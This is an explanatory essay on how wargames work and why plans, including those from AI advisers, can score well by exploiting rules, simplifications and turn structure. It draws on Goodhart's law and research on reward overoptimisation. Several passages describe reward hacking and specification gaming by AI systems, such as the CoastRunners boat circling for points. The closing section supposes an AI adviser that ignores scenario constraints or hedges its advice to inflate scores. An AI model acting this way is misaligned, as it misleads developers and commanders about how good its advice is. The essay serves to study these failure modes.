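# Strategic advice that wins the wargame but not the war: exploiting rules, simplifications and turn structure

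## How wargames work and why advice is judged by them

A wargame is a model of armed conflict in which players make decisions for the opposing sides, see the results and decide again, without using real troops, ships or aircraft. Armed forces use wargames to train officers, try out plans and think about what forces to build. A wargame leaves out most of what happens in a war, so a plan can do well in one for reasons that would not carry over to the conflict it represents. Game designers have long known this to be a nuisance when humans play. The problem becomes harder if people also use the wargame to choose or train an AI adviser, a system that recommends courses of action to human decision-makers.

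Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, borrows his definition from the American wargame designer Peter Perla. On Perla's definition a wargame models or simulates warfare without using "actual military forces", and the decisions of the players on the opposing sides shape the course of events, which shapes their later decisions in turn. Field manoeuvres with real units therefore fall outside it, and so does a computer simulation that runs from start to finish by itself. (Rubel, who chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, is firm on this: a program may assist the players, but there have to be players.)

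Officers need exercises such as wargames because, as McHugh observed in *Fundamentals of War Gaming* (1966), they can practise their profession only in wartime. In 1824 a Prussian artillery lieutenant, von Reisswitz, devised the first wargame for serious military use, and other armies soon copied it.

### One turn of play

*The Complete Wargames Handbook* (Dunnigan, 1997) introduces beginners to wargames with a small board game, *The Drive on Metz*, about the American attempt to take that French city in September 1944. The scenario sets the date, the opening positions and what each side has to achieve. The order of battle, the list of units on each side, gives the American player regiments and armoured groups from three divisions. The German player has a thinner line, with several weak regiments, some of them behind fortifications. Each hexagonal cell on the map is four kilometres across,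 and each turn represents one day. Numbers on each counter show its combat strength and how far it can move. Entering a road cell uses one movement point, and entering a forest cell uses four.

The rules fix a sequence of play, the order in which the sides may act within a turn. The American player moves everything and then carries out every attack; only after that does the German player move and attack. In the opening turn that Dunnigan plays out, the American 358th Regiment, with a strength of four, attacks the German 1126th, with a strength of one. The difference is plus three. The player takes that number to the combat results table, a grid that turns relative strength and a die roll into losses or retreats. Part of the grid for this game runs as follows:

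| Die roll | Difference 0 | +1 | +2 or +3 | +4 or +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defender retreats | Defender retreats | Defender retreats | Defender retreats two cells |
| 2 | No result | Defender retreats | Defender retreats | Defender retreats |
| 3 | No result | No result | Defender retreats | Defender retreats |
| 4 | Attacker retreats | Attacker retreats | No result | Defender retreats |
| 5 | Attacker retreats | Attacker retreats | Attacker retreats | No result |
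| 6 | Attacker retreats | Attacker retreats | Attacker retreats | Attacker retreats |

The Germans are in forest, which shifts the attack two columns to the left, from plus three to zero. Three of the six possible rolls would have driven them back in the open, but in forest only a one does, and a four, five or six drives the Americans back. The die comes up five, so the American regiment retreats one cell. Farther south, three American units attack a single fortified regiment together and push it back two cells.

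The German player moves next. He attacks nobody and takes one SS regiment off the map, because the victory conditions (the goals or points that determine who wins) reward him for removing it. Dunnigan says the points represent the need to send troops to other threatened parts of the front. The second turn begins from the new positions.

A professional game runs the same cycle with more people. In the two-sided games McHugh describes, a director gives both sides a general situation and gives each side its own special situation, which covers its forces and what it would know about the enemy. The Blue players (friendly forces) and the Red players (the opponent) plan and issue orders. A control group, called White, works out the results and reports them to the commanders, who then issue the next round of orders. A move can represent five minutes or much longer. The Center for Strategic and International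 Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has gamed a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in turns of three to four days. Most of its games lasted six to eight turns, according to Breaking Defense (2022), so a typical game covered three to four weeks of war.

### Rules, umpires and models

Adjudication means deciding the outcome of the players' moves. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) calls it rigid when it follows predetermined rules and data, as on the Metz board, and free when umpires rely on their professional judgement. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules determine an outcome, which the umpire may change.

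*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study of how professional games fail, distinguishes a game's database from its models. The database holds the forces and their capabilities. The models, usually lookup tables or equations, use that data to turn a decision into a result.

The way a game resolves combat affects how much its outcome is worth. Rubel is willing to give weight to the outcome of a rigid game, provided the rules represent reality well, because nobody steers it and an analyst can trace the outcome back to its causes. In a free game, the director may need a certain situation to arise by a certain move, and the umpires then work backwards to what must have happened. Rubel thinks such a game can find defects in a plan but cannot show who would win. The *Wargaming Handbook* from CICDE, the French armed forces' joint doctrine centre, makes a compatible recommendation.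 For games that test a concept in support of operational planning, it lists simulations with rigid rules, generally built on algorithms. The games best suited to grading a plan are thus those that need the least human judgement to get from the rules to a result.

### Why a wargame has to simplify

McHugh compares a wargame's model to a globe, which copies only the salient features of the earth. In one of his examples of how designers simplify, a fighter comes within 12 miles of a bomber. The rules can play this out in steps, with an 80 per cent chance that the fighter detects the bomber, a 90 per cent chance that it then reaches a firing position and a 70 per cent chance that it then destroys its target. Or the designer can multiply these chances (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5) and give the fighter an even chance of a kill. The single number saves time in a game for fleet commanders and probably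 does no harm there, but it would be useless in a game about radar, since nothing a player did about detection could change it. Weuve and colleagues warn that a simple air-combat model that works well enough in a game about supply may fail when reused in a game about air combat.

Adding detail does not always make a wargame better. The first rules at the Naval War College filled four pages, and the last complete set, published in 1950, filled 80, not counting tables. McHugh complains that rules often pile up until a game is too unwieldy for its purpose. Rubel adds that a perfect representation of reality would be reality, and that clutter can hide the relationship a game is meant to show, which he considers at least as damaging as leaving out something significant. He wants games to be as realistic as possible, but without details that have no clear relation to their purpose.

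The Taiwan game made some large simplifications. Its designers acknowledged the importance of nuclear weapons but excluded them. They also paralysed the Taiwanese forces for the whole first turn, to represent events such as a cyberattack in the opening hours. These choices are defensible for a question about a conventional invasion, but they would be errors if somebody used the results to argue about nuclear escalation.

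### What a result can show

Rubel argues that games yield conditional knowledge, which he calls "indicative." A game can indicate what might happen in a projected war and which causes might lead to which effects, but someone then has to judge whether the conditions hold outside the game. It cannot truly predict what will happen, because the opponent chooses freely and no commander can control the thousands of small accidents in a war.

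Some wargame findings depend on fewer assumptions than others. In 1905 Major General Grierson ran a five-month British game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days, but according to the Ministry of Defence, it took 34 in the game because too few transports were available. That finding hardly depends on how Grierson's umpires resolved the battles. In the same game, Germany won before the British and Belgians could organise a response, but that result rested on many more assumptions.

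Chance can also distort a wargame's result. Rubel describes a teaching game in which a small Red force wrecked a larger Blue fleet because Red, needing a one or a two on a ten-sided die, rolled one or the other five times in a row. The probability of that is 0.2 to the fifth power, or about three in ten thousand. "This is a dice game, not a capabilities game!" a Blue player complained. Organisers run most wargames only once, so they have no other results to compare with a freak one. Repeating a game reduces the effect of lucky rolls but not of a wrong number in the table, which is equally wrong every time.

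Rubel calls such errors game artifacts, or "defects of simulation that corrupt a game's cause-and-effect relationships". For example, an umpire might read from the wrong weapons table, and every later decision would build on the mistake. A faulty display might also show a Red unit far from its true position, and Blue would react to it. If the designers meant Blue to be misinformed, as commanders often are, the confusion is part of the model and not an artifact. Players can also be a source of artifacts, for instance when the controllers forbid Red so many reasonable actions that the Red players stop trying.

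Artifacts can also be mistaken for confirmation. Rubel imagines two games in which several ships of the same type sink. In one, the umpires were examining how well the ship defends itself, while in the other they sank ships deliberately to give the staffs damage reports to handle. He admits that the example is contrived, but an analyst who only counted sinkings would wrongly conclude that the two games confirm each other. An exploit, which the next section defines, need not involve a defect, since a player can take advantage of a sensible simplification.

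### The exercise in place of the war

War hardly ever lets anyone judge a plan by comparing its results with what the alternatives would have achieved. Staffs write most of their plans for wars that never break out. When a war does come, the commander carries out one plan, and nobody learns how the rejected ones would have done. Even the chosen plan produces only one outcome, which also depends on luck and the enemy's mistakes, and as Rubel notes, a right decision can still end in failure.

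So advice is judged by the result of the exercise instead of the outcome of a war. Military headquarters use course-of-action wargames to compare candidate plans before choosing one, and the British Ministry of Defence says this is probably the most common form of wargaming in defence. CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* reports 24 runs of the Taiwan game and concludes that the United States must strengthen deterrence immediately. The invasion failed in most runs, with heavy losses on all sides. In September 2026, the ministry's laboratory, Dstl (2026), said its wargames of the past year included tests of future force structure for the Defence Investment Plan.

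Occasionally a wargame's result can be compared with a real war. On 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the US Joint Staff asked the designer Mark Herman to adapt his commercial board game *Gulf Strike*, and play began that afternoon. When planners later ran it with real force data, the simulated war lasted two turns, with almost no American losses. The actual ground war lasted about a hundred hours, with light American losses. The similarity is evidence that the game was realistic, but it doesn't show how a different plan would have fared.

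Scoring an AI adviser by exercises would extend the practice. The adviser would receive the scenario and the reports, and recommend a course of action. Players or a program would carry it out, and the game would return an exercise score, such as victory points, the ratio of losses or the ground held at the end. Developers would repeat this over many games and keep the adviser with the best average, or use the score for further training. They want real-world value, meaning advice that would serve its purpose in the conflict the game represents, but they would have no measurement of it at any stage.

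The need for many repetitions also changes the exercise. Experienced umpires cannot sit through thousands of games, so adjudication would have to be rigid, and no umpire could reject an absurd result. If programs play both sides, the exercise is no longer a wargame in Rubel's sense. Weuve and colleagues, following Perla, regard a game's models as "devices to move play along" and advise against using them to measure whether a player has succeeded, which is how an automatic score uses them.

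McHugh reports that most wargames in his day named no winner. One of his reasons was that the director has to end the game at some point, and a fleet that has just fired its last missile may appear to have won when it might well lose if play went on for another day. Human players can dispute the result afterwards, and he says they often do. An automatic score would count the fleet's win every time it happened.

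## What an exploit is and why choosing by score finds them

An exploit is a move whose advantage depends on a feature of the game that has no counterpart in the conflict it represents. The move raises the exercise score, but the gain disappears if somebody corrects the feature. Weuve and colleagues give an example from NAVTAG, a computerised naval game once used for training. The computer normally advanced in two-minute turns but switched to 30-second turns when missiles were on their way. One naval officer kept his radars off until the turns got shorter. He then knew that an attack was coming, so he turned the radars on and fired at the incoming missiles.

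Keeping radars off is a real tactic, because a ship's radar signals can give away its position. The drawback is that the ship may notice an attack too late. In NAVTAG, the change in turn length removed this drawback by giving a warning that no captain at sea gets. If the programmers had kept every turn the same length, the officer would have had to choose between hiding and keeping watch. He might still have gained something by hiding, and that part of his success was not an exploit.

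In principle, an analyst could measure an exploit by playing a plan in the game as it stands and again with the suspect feature corrected, then seeing how much of its lead over other plans disappears. The comparison has to be with other plans because many of a wargame's unrealistic features affect all plans about equally. In the CSIS game, for example, the paralysis of Taiwan's forces during the first turn helps every Chinese landing plan, so by itself it gives none of them a lead. But a plan whose landing would work only against paralysed defenders would be exploiting that feature.

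An exploit can rely on a sensible simplification as well as on a mistake. In McHugh's simplified air-combat rule, a fighter that meets a bomber has an even chance of shooting it down, whatever the bomber does. Suppose a player sends the bomber by a short, high route on which the fighter is certain to detect it. In the step-by-step version of the rule, the chance of losing the bomber would rise from about 0.5 to 0.63 (1.0 × 0.9 × 0.7). Under the simplified rule it stays at 0.5, so the player can exploit the rule by taking the shorter route without a higher chance of loss.

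### Cheating, luck, error and cunning

Weuve and colleagues distinguish three levels of rules, following the game designers Katie Salen and Eric Zimmerman. Operational rules are the written instructions that players need, constitutive rules are the formal logic underneath, and implicit rules cover etiquette and good sportsmanship. In tic-tac-toe, the operational rules tell players to take turns marking a three-by-three grid until somebody has three in a row. In a game called 3-to-15, players claim numbers from one to nine and try to hold three that add up to 15. Its instructions are different, but its constitutive rules are the same, because the nine numbers fit into a three-by-three square in which every line adds up to 15. Both games also have an implicit rule that a player cannot avoid losing by refusing to take a turn.

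An exploit obeys the operational rules. The NAVTAG officer did nothing that the instructions forbade. His advantage came from the constitutive rules, which tied the length of a turn to the presence of missiles. Whether he broke an implicit rule depends on whether the participants saw the exercise as a competition, where using the turn length is skilful play, or as practice for war, where it is bad form.

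Salen and Zimmerman also describe five types of player:

- A standard player accepts the rules and has no particular stake in the game.
- A dedicated player is keener and puts up with far more complicated games.
- An unsportsmanlike player wants to win badly enough to break implicit rules, but keeps to the written ones.
- A cheater breaks the written rules in secret.
- A spoil-sport refuses to acknowledge the game at all.

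Weuve and colleagues think that outright cheating is rare in professional wargames, but they warn that dedicated players as well as unsportsmanlike ones may use what Salen and Zimmerman call a degenerative strategy, "a way of playing a game that ensures victory every time". Such a strategy usually relies on a design flaw. It is an extreme kind of exploit, and others may add only a little to the score.

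A player using an exploit gives only orders that the game accepts and leaves the game itself unchanged. Cheating breaks the operational rules, for instance by looking at the opponent's map, while tampering alters the software, such as the recorded score or the file that holds a missile's range. An exploit also differs from luck because it works again when the game is replayed under the same rules. In a replay of Rubel's teaching game, Red would almost certainly not have had the same lucky rolls.

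Honest errors are harder to separate from exploits. If an umpire misreads a table, the resulting advantage isn't an exploit, because the player didn't choose the move for it and the mistake probably won't recur in the next game. But a wrong number in the table itself is a lasting feature of the game, and a plan that gets its lead from that number is an exploit, even if the player honestly believed the number. He has done nothing wrong, but his plan would do worse in a war than it did in the game. The definition doesn't depend on the player's intentions, so it also applies to a computer program.

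Ambushes, feints and lies are legitimate cunning. They work in war and in games because the enemy has to act on incomplete information. How odd a move looks is a poor guide to whether it is an exploit. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that onlookers thought might be the operator's mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a real discovery about Go. But Go does not represent anything outside itself, so a winning move in Go cannot be an exploit in the sense used here. A wargame represents a war, so a strange winning move in one could be either a real discovery or an exploit.

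### Specification gaming and Goodhart's law

AI researchers use the wider term specification gaming for satisfying a stated objective literally while missing its purpose. Dharna and colleagues use it as another name for reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates the two. It reserves "reward hacking" for what a model learns to do in training, and studies specification gaming in models already in use.

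A well-known example comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Researchers rewarded a program with the in-game score, assuming a high score would mean finishing the race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat kept catching fire and crashing into others, yet it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

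In CoastRunners the fault lay in the score. Dharna and colleagues distinguish such cases from those in which the score is reasonable but the simulated world is faulty. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, for instance, the seekers learned to ride a box to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let them push themselves along without touching the ground. Wargames can have either fault. Weuve and colleagues mention players who win by starting a global war, which the designers had thought too obviously bad to need ruling out in the victory conditions. A wrong number in a combat table is a fault in the simulated world.

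Goodhart's law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody relies on them for control. The law is better known in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, quoted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

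In the video game NetHack, for example, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and bring it back to the surface. Programs almost never manage this, so researchers usually train them to earn points for killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring programs stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters. Points were a bad measure of progress for programs trained to get them, although they had looked like a sensible one.

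An exploit is a single move, whereas Goodhart's law describes how the link between score and value changes across a whole population of plans when somebody chooses the highest-scoring ones.

### The selection effect

Let *V* be a plan's real-world value, *e* the error that the game adds, and *S* = *V* + *e* the exercise score. This error remains even after enough replays to average out the dice. It is positive if the game's peculiarities help the plan and negative if they hurt it. Suppose that *V* and *e* are independent and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. An average plan then has a value of 0, and about one plan in six has a value above 1.

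The variances of independent quantities add, so *S* is normal with variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.54 on average, and the highest of 1,000 draws is 3.24. The highest-scoring of ten plans therefore has an expected score of 1.41 × 1.54, or about 2.2, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has an expected score of about 4.6.

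Only the sum of *V* and *e* affects the choice, and the two have the same distribution. By symmetry, each makes up half of the winning score on average.

| Plans compared | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected value | Winner's expected error | Expected value of the truly best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

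In this calculation, the plan with the highest score owes, on average, half of that score to the game's errors, even though nobody went looking for loopholes. Robotics researchers call a version of this effect simulation optimization bias. The plan that is actually best often loses because the error in its score was small or negative.

Still, comparing more plans is worthwhile here. The winner's value rises from 1.09 to 2.29, though slowly, because the highest of *n* normal draws grows only roughly as √(2 ln *n*). Some evidence suggests that real systems behave like this. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) had a large language model compare pairs of answers, trained smaller models to imitate its preferences, and used the smaller models to choose new answers. True quality, as judged by the large model, rose with the square root of the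 logarithm of the number of comparisons. They liken the process to choosing among normal draws using noisy comparisons.

The half-and-half split holds only when value and error have equal variances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that, when value and error are independent and normal, each contributes to the expected score in proportion to its variance. If the error's variance is 4 instead of 1, only a fifth of the expected score is value. The best of 1,000 plans then has an expected score of 7.25 and an expected value of 1.45. The less accurate game therefore selects a worse plan, on average, and gives it a higher score.

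Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, reached a related result about decision analysis without assuming normal distributions or independent errors. They assume only that each estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many studies, whatever the true values are. Even then, someone who always chooses the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed.

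Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero. In Smith and Winkler's own example, which has ten equally good options with independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 1.54 standard deviations of the error. This is more than the 1.09 in the table because the winner's lead comes entirely from error when the options are equally good.

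Errors that affect all the options do less harm to the choice between them. If a game overstates the range of Blue's missiles and this helps all of Blue's plans equally, the error misleads people about whether Blue would win but not about which plan is best.

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, in which analysts combine each estimate with a prior expectation and choose by the result. In the example with equal variances, this halves every score. The expectation is then correct, but the same plan still ranks first because the order of the scores hasn't changed. The remedy can change the choice if analysts know that some plans' scores are less reliable than others. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities, which is a serious difficulty when wars so seldom provide data.

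### When higher scores stop bringing better plans

The steady rise in value depends on the shape of the normal distribution, in which extreme errors are very rare. A score of 4.6 could come from a value of 2.3 and an error of 2.3, or from a value of 0 and an error of 4.6. Under the normal curve the even split is about 200 times as likely, because one very large deviation is much rarer than two moderate ones together. This can reverse if the error has a heavier tail than the value, meaning that extremes are less rare for the error. An enormous score then most likely comes from an enormous error in an otherwise ordinary plan.

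A loophole can have a similar effect. If each plan in the normal example also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a loophole worth ten extra points, the chance that at least one plan has it is 1 per cent among ten plans and 63 per cent among 1,000. A plan with the loophole nearly always wins. It doesn't need to be good to win, so its value is usually close to average. The winner's expected value is about 1.1 with ten plans, rises to 1.6 with 100 and falls to about 1.0 with 1,000. A much larger search would raise it again, because it would find many plans with the loophole and pick the best of them. By contrast, if the errors have no upper limit and a heavy enough tail, a larger search can always find a bigger error.

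In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove results of this kind for someone who accepts only options scoring above a threshold and keeps raising that threshold. They assume that value and error are independent and that value has a finite mean. In one theorem, the error is heavy-tailed in a strict sense (when two such errors add up to something huge, nearly all of it comes from one of them), and extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. As the threshold rises, expected value then returns to the average of all the options, so choosing by score ends up no better than choosing at random. In the other theorem, the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential curve, as the normal curve's does, and value has no upper limit. Expected value then rises without limit.

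El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied what happens when people choose things by a measure, and their examples include strategic plans. In one case they studied, value has an upper limit and error follows a heavy-tailed power law. As selection becomes stricter, value first rises and then falls sharply. Their rough calculation suggests that if score and value have a correlation of 0.9, taking less than the top 49 per cent of options can be counterproductive. Safely taking the top 1 per cent would need a correlation of 0.99995, which any wargame is unlikely to come close to.

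Independence is also a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of value, but only mediocre plans have any error. As the threshold rises, the accepted plans become mediocre, because only mediocre plans can reach extreme scores.

The problem can be worse if bad plans have the largest errors. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) allow normally distributed value and error to be correlated. Each extra point of score then changes value by an average of (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) points, where *a* is the variance of value, *b* the variance of error and *c* their covariance. They assume that value varies more than error, which keeps this change positive. If error varies more, the change can be negative. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers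 value by an average of a quarter of a point. This could happen in a game that leaves out casualties, where the most reckless plans would have the largest errors.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed such a decline in language models. They treated one model's scores as the true measure of quality and trained a second model to predict them. When they optimised against the second model's predictions, the true score first rose and then fell, which independent normal errors cannot explain. They attribute the fall mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which hard optimisation leads to outputs unlike those on which the predictions were accurate. The same may well be true of wargames, whose designers test them mainly on the plans they expect.

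Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work by Skalse and others showing that, apart from trivial cases, a score is safe from such gaming only if it ranks every possible policy in the same order as the true goal does. No simplified model of war can be guaranteed to produce such a score. An alternative is to search less. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed, imperfect objective tends towards catastrophic outcomes, and that limiting its capability by the right amount can produce good ones. Similarly, in the loophole example, comparing 100 plans gives a better result than comparing ten or 1,000. But a developer who sees only the scores cannot tell when to stop, because the scores keep rising after the chosen plan's real value has begun to fall.

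## Disputing the premises of the exercise

A player who expects to lose a wargame can challenge the game itself. Rubel calls this "fighting the scenario" and says it happens in very different kinds of games. Players object to the story, the structure or the forces on each side as a hedge against losing. They can drop the objection if their plan works and blame the scenario if it fails.

Fighting the scenario resembles an exploit because it offers an excuse for defeat that wouldn't count in war, such as that the enemy had too many ships. But it isn't a move within the game, and the player's objection may be correct. A commander planning a real operation is supposed to question its assumptions and may properly ask for more troops.

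### Why players object

One reason is reputation. Weuve and colleagues note that players often behave differently when officials from their own service or command are watching. Downes-Martin (2012), in *Your boss, players and sponsor*, a practitioner's account from the US Naval War College, draws on research into scientific fraud. In nearly all cases, the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce a single experiment exactly. He thinks all three conditions may be true of the senior people around any important wargame.

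Players may also be defending their service. Weuve and colleagues note that an armed service can invest much of its self-worth in one mission, such as air superiority for the US Air Force. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017), the report of a working group of experienced wargamers, blames careerism and hostility to other services for the worst of the games that mislead decision-makers. The same motives could lead a player to attack an honest game whose result favours a rival service.

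Other players object because they have stopped believing the information in the game. Rubel describes one such case in an essay appended to the study by Weuve and colleagues. In a large game, one symbol on a shared electronic map sometimes stood for several Red units, which the players did not know. When Blue destroyed some of these units, the overworked umpires reported it by text chat but left the map unchanged. The Blue commanders decided they could not trust the map at all.

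Controllers can alienate players by telling them too little as well as by restricting them too much. In freely adjudicated games, Blue may learn what percentage of its force it has lost but not why, and umpires tell players who ask for details not to get "into the tactical weeds". These players may sincerely think the result is arbitrary, and they could be right, because according to Rubel the umpires may not know exactly why they ruled as they did.

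### From refusing a premise to giving up

Some players refuse to accept a premise. The staff of the Japanese Combined Fleet rehearsed the 1942 attack on Midway in a wargame. Somebody asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed Vice Admiral Nagumo's carriers while they were raiding the island. The plan depended on surprise and there was no time to write another, so the planners, in Rubel's account, seem to have ignored the question. They did not add searches in the direction an ambush would come from. In the battle, aircraft from American carriers sank all four of Nagumo's carriers.

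The umpires of the same game also restored a Japanese carrier that American level bombers had sunk on a lucky die roll. Level bombers were generally ineffective against ships. Historians have cited the reversal as evidence of Japanese overconfidence, but Rubel defends it because the umpires were trying to stop a freak roll from deciding a game about capabilities.

A player can also demand extra forces. Suppose the American player in Dunnigan's Metz game protests that no general would have attacked with so few regiments. If the director gives him another division, the game no longer tests the attack that the Americans could have made. If the director refuses, the player can blame a defeat on the shortage of troops. Senior players sometimes go further and change the game while it is running. Downes-Martin watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game, which seriously damaged the results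 for the four-star officer who had sponsored it. He blames the game director for lacking the skill and courage to object.

Some players declare a result impossible, as happened in the Sigma games, which the Pentagon's Joint Staff ran from 1962 to 1967 to explore the growing conflict in Southeast Asia. Unlike most military games, these included American public opinion. Control's rulings on public opinion turned out to be right, but the wargaming researcher Jacquelyn Schneider says in the Hoover Institution's podcast interview *Games People Play* (2024) that they made many players very angry, because the players did not believe the public would care so much.

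Finally, a player can disengage. Frank (2011), in *Unexpected game calculations in educational wargaming*, studied cadets who played a commercial strategy game in a war science course. When the game calculated unexpected battle results, cadets could come to reject the idea that it portrayed warfare accurately, an attitude Frank calls gamer mode. Disengagement is harder to notice than an argument because a disengaged player, unlike a spoil-sport, may keep giving orders. An analyst may then mistake careless orders for evidence of how a commander would decide.

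### An excuse or a finding

There are good reasons to make players accept the scenario. A player who can always object to it never has to learn that his plan was bad. Changes during play also have effects that nobody has time to work out. Downes-Martin points out that directors choose senior players for their operational experience, which does not make them game designers. He grants that a player's idea might have been good while the game was still being designed. If a change goes ahead anyway, he wants the game's report to record who asked for it and how it probably affected the results.

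On the other hand, the premise may be false, and the players may be the first to notice. In his essay for Weuve and colleagues, Rubel recalls a large game for war college students in which a program called the Rand Strategic Assessment System calculated the outcomes. Blue's air commanders kept complaining about their results. After much digging, the staff discovered that the program gave Blue's tactical aircraft only 25 per cent effectiveness at night. That part of the program predated infrared imaging and night-vision goggles, and nobody had updated it. Rubel hates to think what decisions people might have based on the program in the meantime.

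Players have less reason to dispute a false premise that makes them look good. In the US Navy's Global war game of 2000, a small cell of experts stood in for the national leadership. Under pressure from the game's directors, the cell made fast, aggressive decisions, which allowed Blue's commanders to strike first and win an overwhelming victory. The official report praised the speed of command that computer networks had made possible. Rubel, who observed the game, thinks the portrayal of the national leadership was too unrealistic to support that judgement, so a player who objected to it on the first day would have helped the Navy.

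Downes-Martin and colleagues list testing stated and implied assumptions among the features of games that made a useful difference. War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* recommends stronger teams for the other parties to a conflict, because players who want their own side to succeed have a reason to criticise Blue's ideas honestly. Both practices depend on players being free to say that the premises are wrong.

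### Testing an objection

Three questions help to separate a hedge from a finding:

- Did the player object before knowing the result?
- Would the objection count just as much against a result that favoured his side?
- If the organisers repaired the premise, would he accept whatever outcome followed?

A player who can answer yes to all three has given up the protection that makes fighting the scenario attractive. The Midway umpires, for example, could have asked whether they would have restored an American carrier sunk by an equally lucky roll.

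The complaint by General Curtis LeMay, the chief of staff of the US Air Force, is harder to judge. In the first Sigma game of 1964, the United States failed to defeat the Viet Cong and became stuck in a years-long war, with more than 500,000 American soldiers in Southeast Asia. LeMay favoured strategic bombing, and according to Schneider he complained that Control had not adjudicated it well enough.

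He made this complaint after the result, which counts against him, but not heavily. The archive record of the Hoover Institution's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report* describes a game with free adjudication, so he probably had no table of bombing effects to challenge beforehand.

LeMay's complaint that the game undervalued air power was also one-sided, because it would not apply to a game in which bombing had succeeded. Control had to guess how much bombing North Vietnam could endure and how the public in several countries would react. Some officials raised the broader doubt that nobody could model these things, and Schneider concedes the point. That doubt would apply equally whether bombing failed or succeeded.

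It is less clear whether LeMay would have accepted a repaired game. The second game of 1964, played that September, ended in much the same way. *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) reports that the findings stayed consistent across the series despite changes in scenario, rules and players. But repetition would not have corrected any mistake about bombing that Control made every time. A fair repair would have required LeMay to predict how much damage the bombing would do and how North Vietnam's leaders would respond, and to agree to accept the outcome. Control could then have replayed the game using his estimates.

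Schneider and Ganz say that, like LeMay, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought the games useless and biased. McNamara complained that they put human emotions ahead of rational calculations of damage. But the director of the CIA, John McCone, and the under secretary of state, George Ball, lost confidence in bombing because of the games. Ball asked his superior why the government was considering air attacks on the North when a recent wargame had shown them to be ineffective.

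LeMay's objection looks more like a hedge than a finding, though it could still have been correct. The war did not settle the matter, because the bombing campaign that began in March 1965 followed the gradual approach that President Johnson and McNamara preferred, not the much heavier bombing that LeMay wanted.

Blue's air commanders in the student game were right, though they would have done no better on the first two questions, because they complained after seeing the results and about their own aircraft. The questions show how far to trust the person who objects, but somebody still has to examine the model to learn whether the premise is false.

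### Advice that no result can count against

An AI adviser has no career to protect, but the way developers score it could produce similar habits. This argument is based on how scoring works, and its examples and numbers are invented.

Suppose a scenario bars Blue from a neighbouring country's airfields for the first week. The adviser's plan bases fighters there from the second day, arguing that the neighbour will surely relent. A person or a language model grading the written plan might give it high marks, because everything after that assumption is sensible. But a program that carries out the orders would not move the fighters, and the plan would probably fail.

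Carrying out the orders is the better test of whether the adviser respected the scenario, but it would also penalise an adviser that was right about the neighbour. To avoid this, developers could require a plan that keeps to the scenario and let the adviser state its objection separately, with a prediction of how the result would change if the airfields were open. They could then run the game with the airfields closed and with them open, and score the prediction.

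Over-hedged advice more closely resembles the player's excuse. Suppose an adviser recommends an attack in each of 100 games, and half of the attacks succeed. It adds to every recommendation that the attack will work provided the weather stays clear, the bridges hold and the enemy's morale breaks. All three conditions hold in 40 of the successes and ten of the failures. If the developers discard every game in which a condition failed, the adviser's success rate rises from 50 per cent to 80 per cent (40 out of 50), and with enough conditions they would discard every defeat. A commander who followed the advice every time would still win only half the battles.

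Ignoring the conditions would be unfair to careful advice. "Attack if the bridge is standing at dawn, otherwise wait" is useful, and an adviser should not lose points for an attack it advised against. But a commander can check the bridge before giving the order, whereas he can learn whether the enemy's morale will break only by attacking. Developers could therefore accept only conditions that somebody can check in time, require an instruction for when each one fails, and count every game.

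They could also make the adviser state a probability of success. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower scores are better. For plans that succeed 80 per cent of the time, an adviser that always says 50 per cent scores 0.25, one that says 80 per cent averages 0.16, and one that claims certainty averages 0.20. The score penalises both vagueness and overconfidence. It does not measure the quality of the plan, since an adviser could recommend a hopeless attack, give it no chance of success, and score a perfect 0 when it fails.

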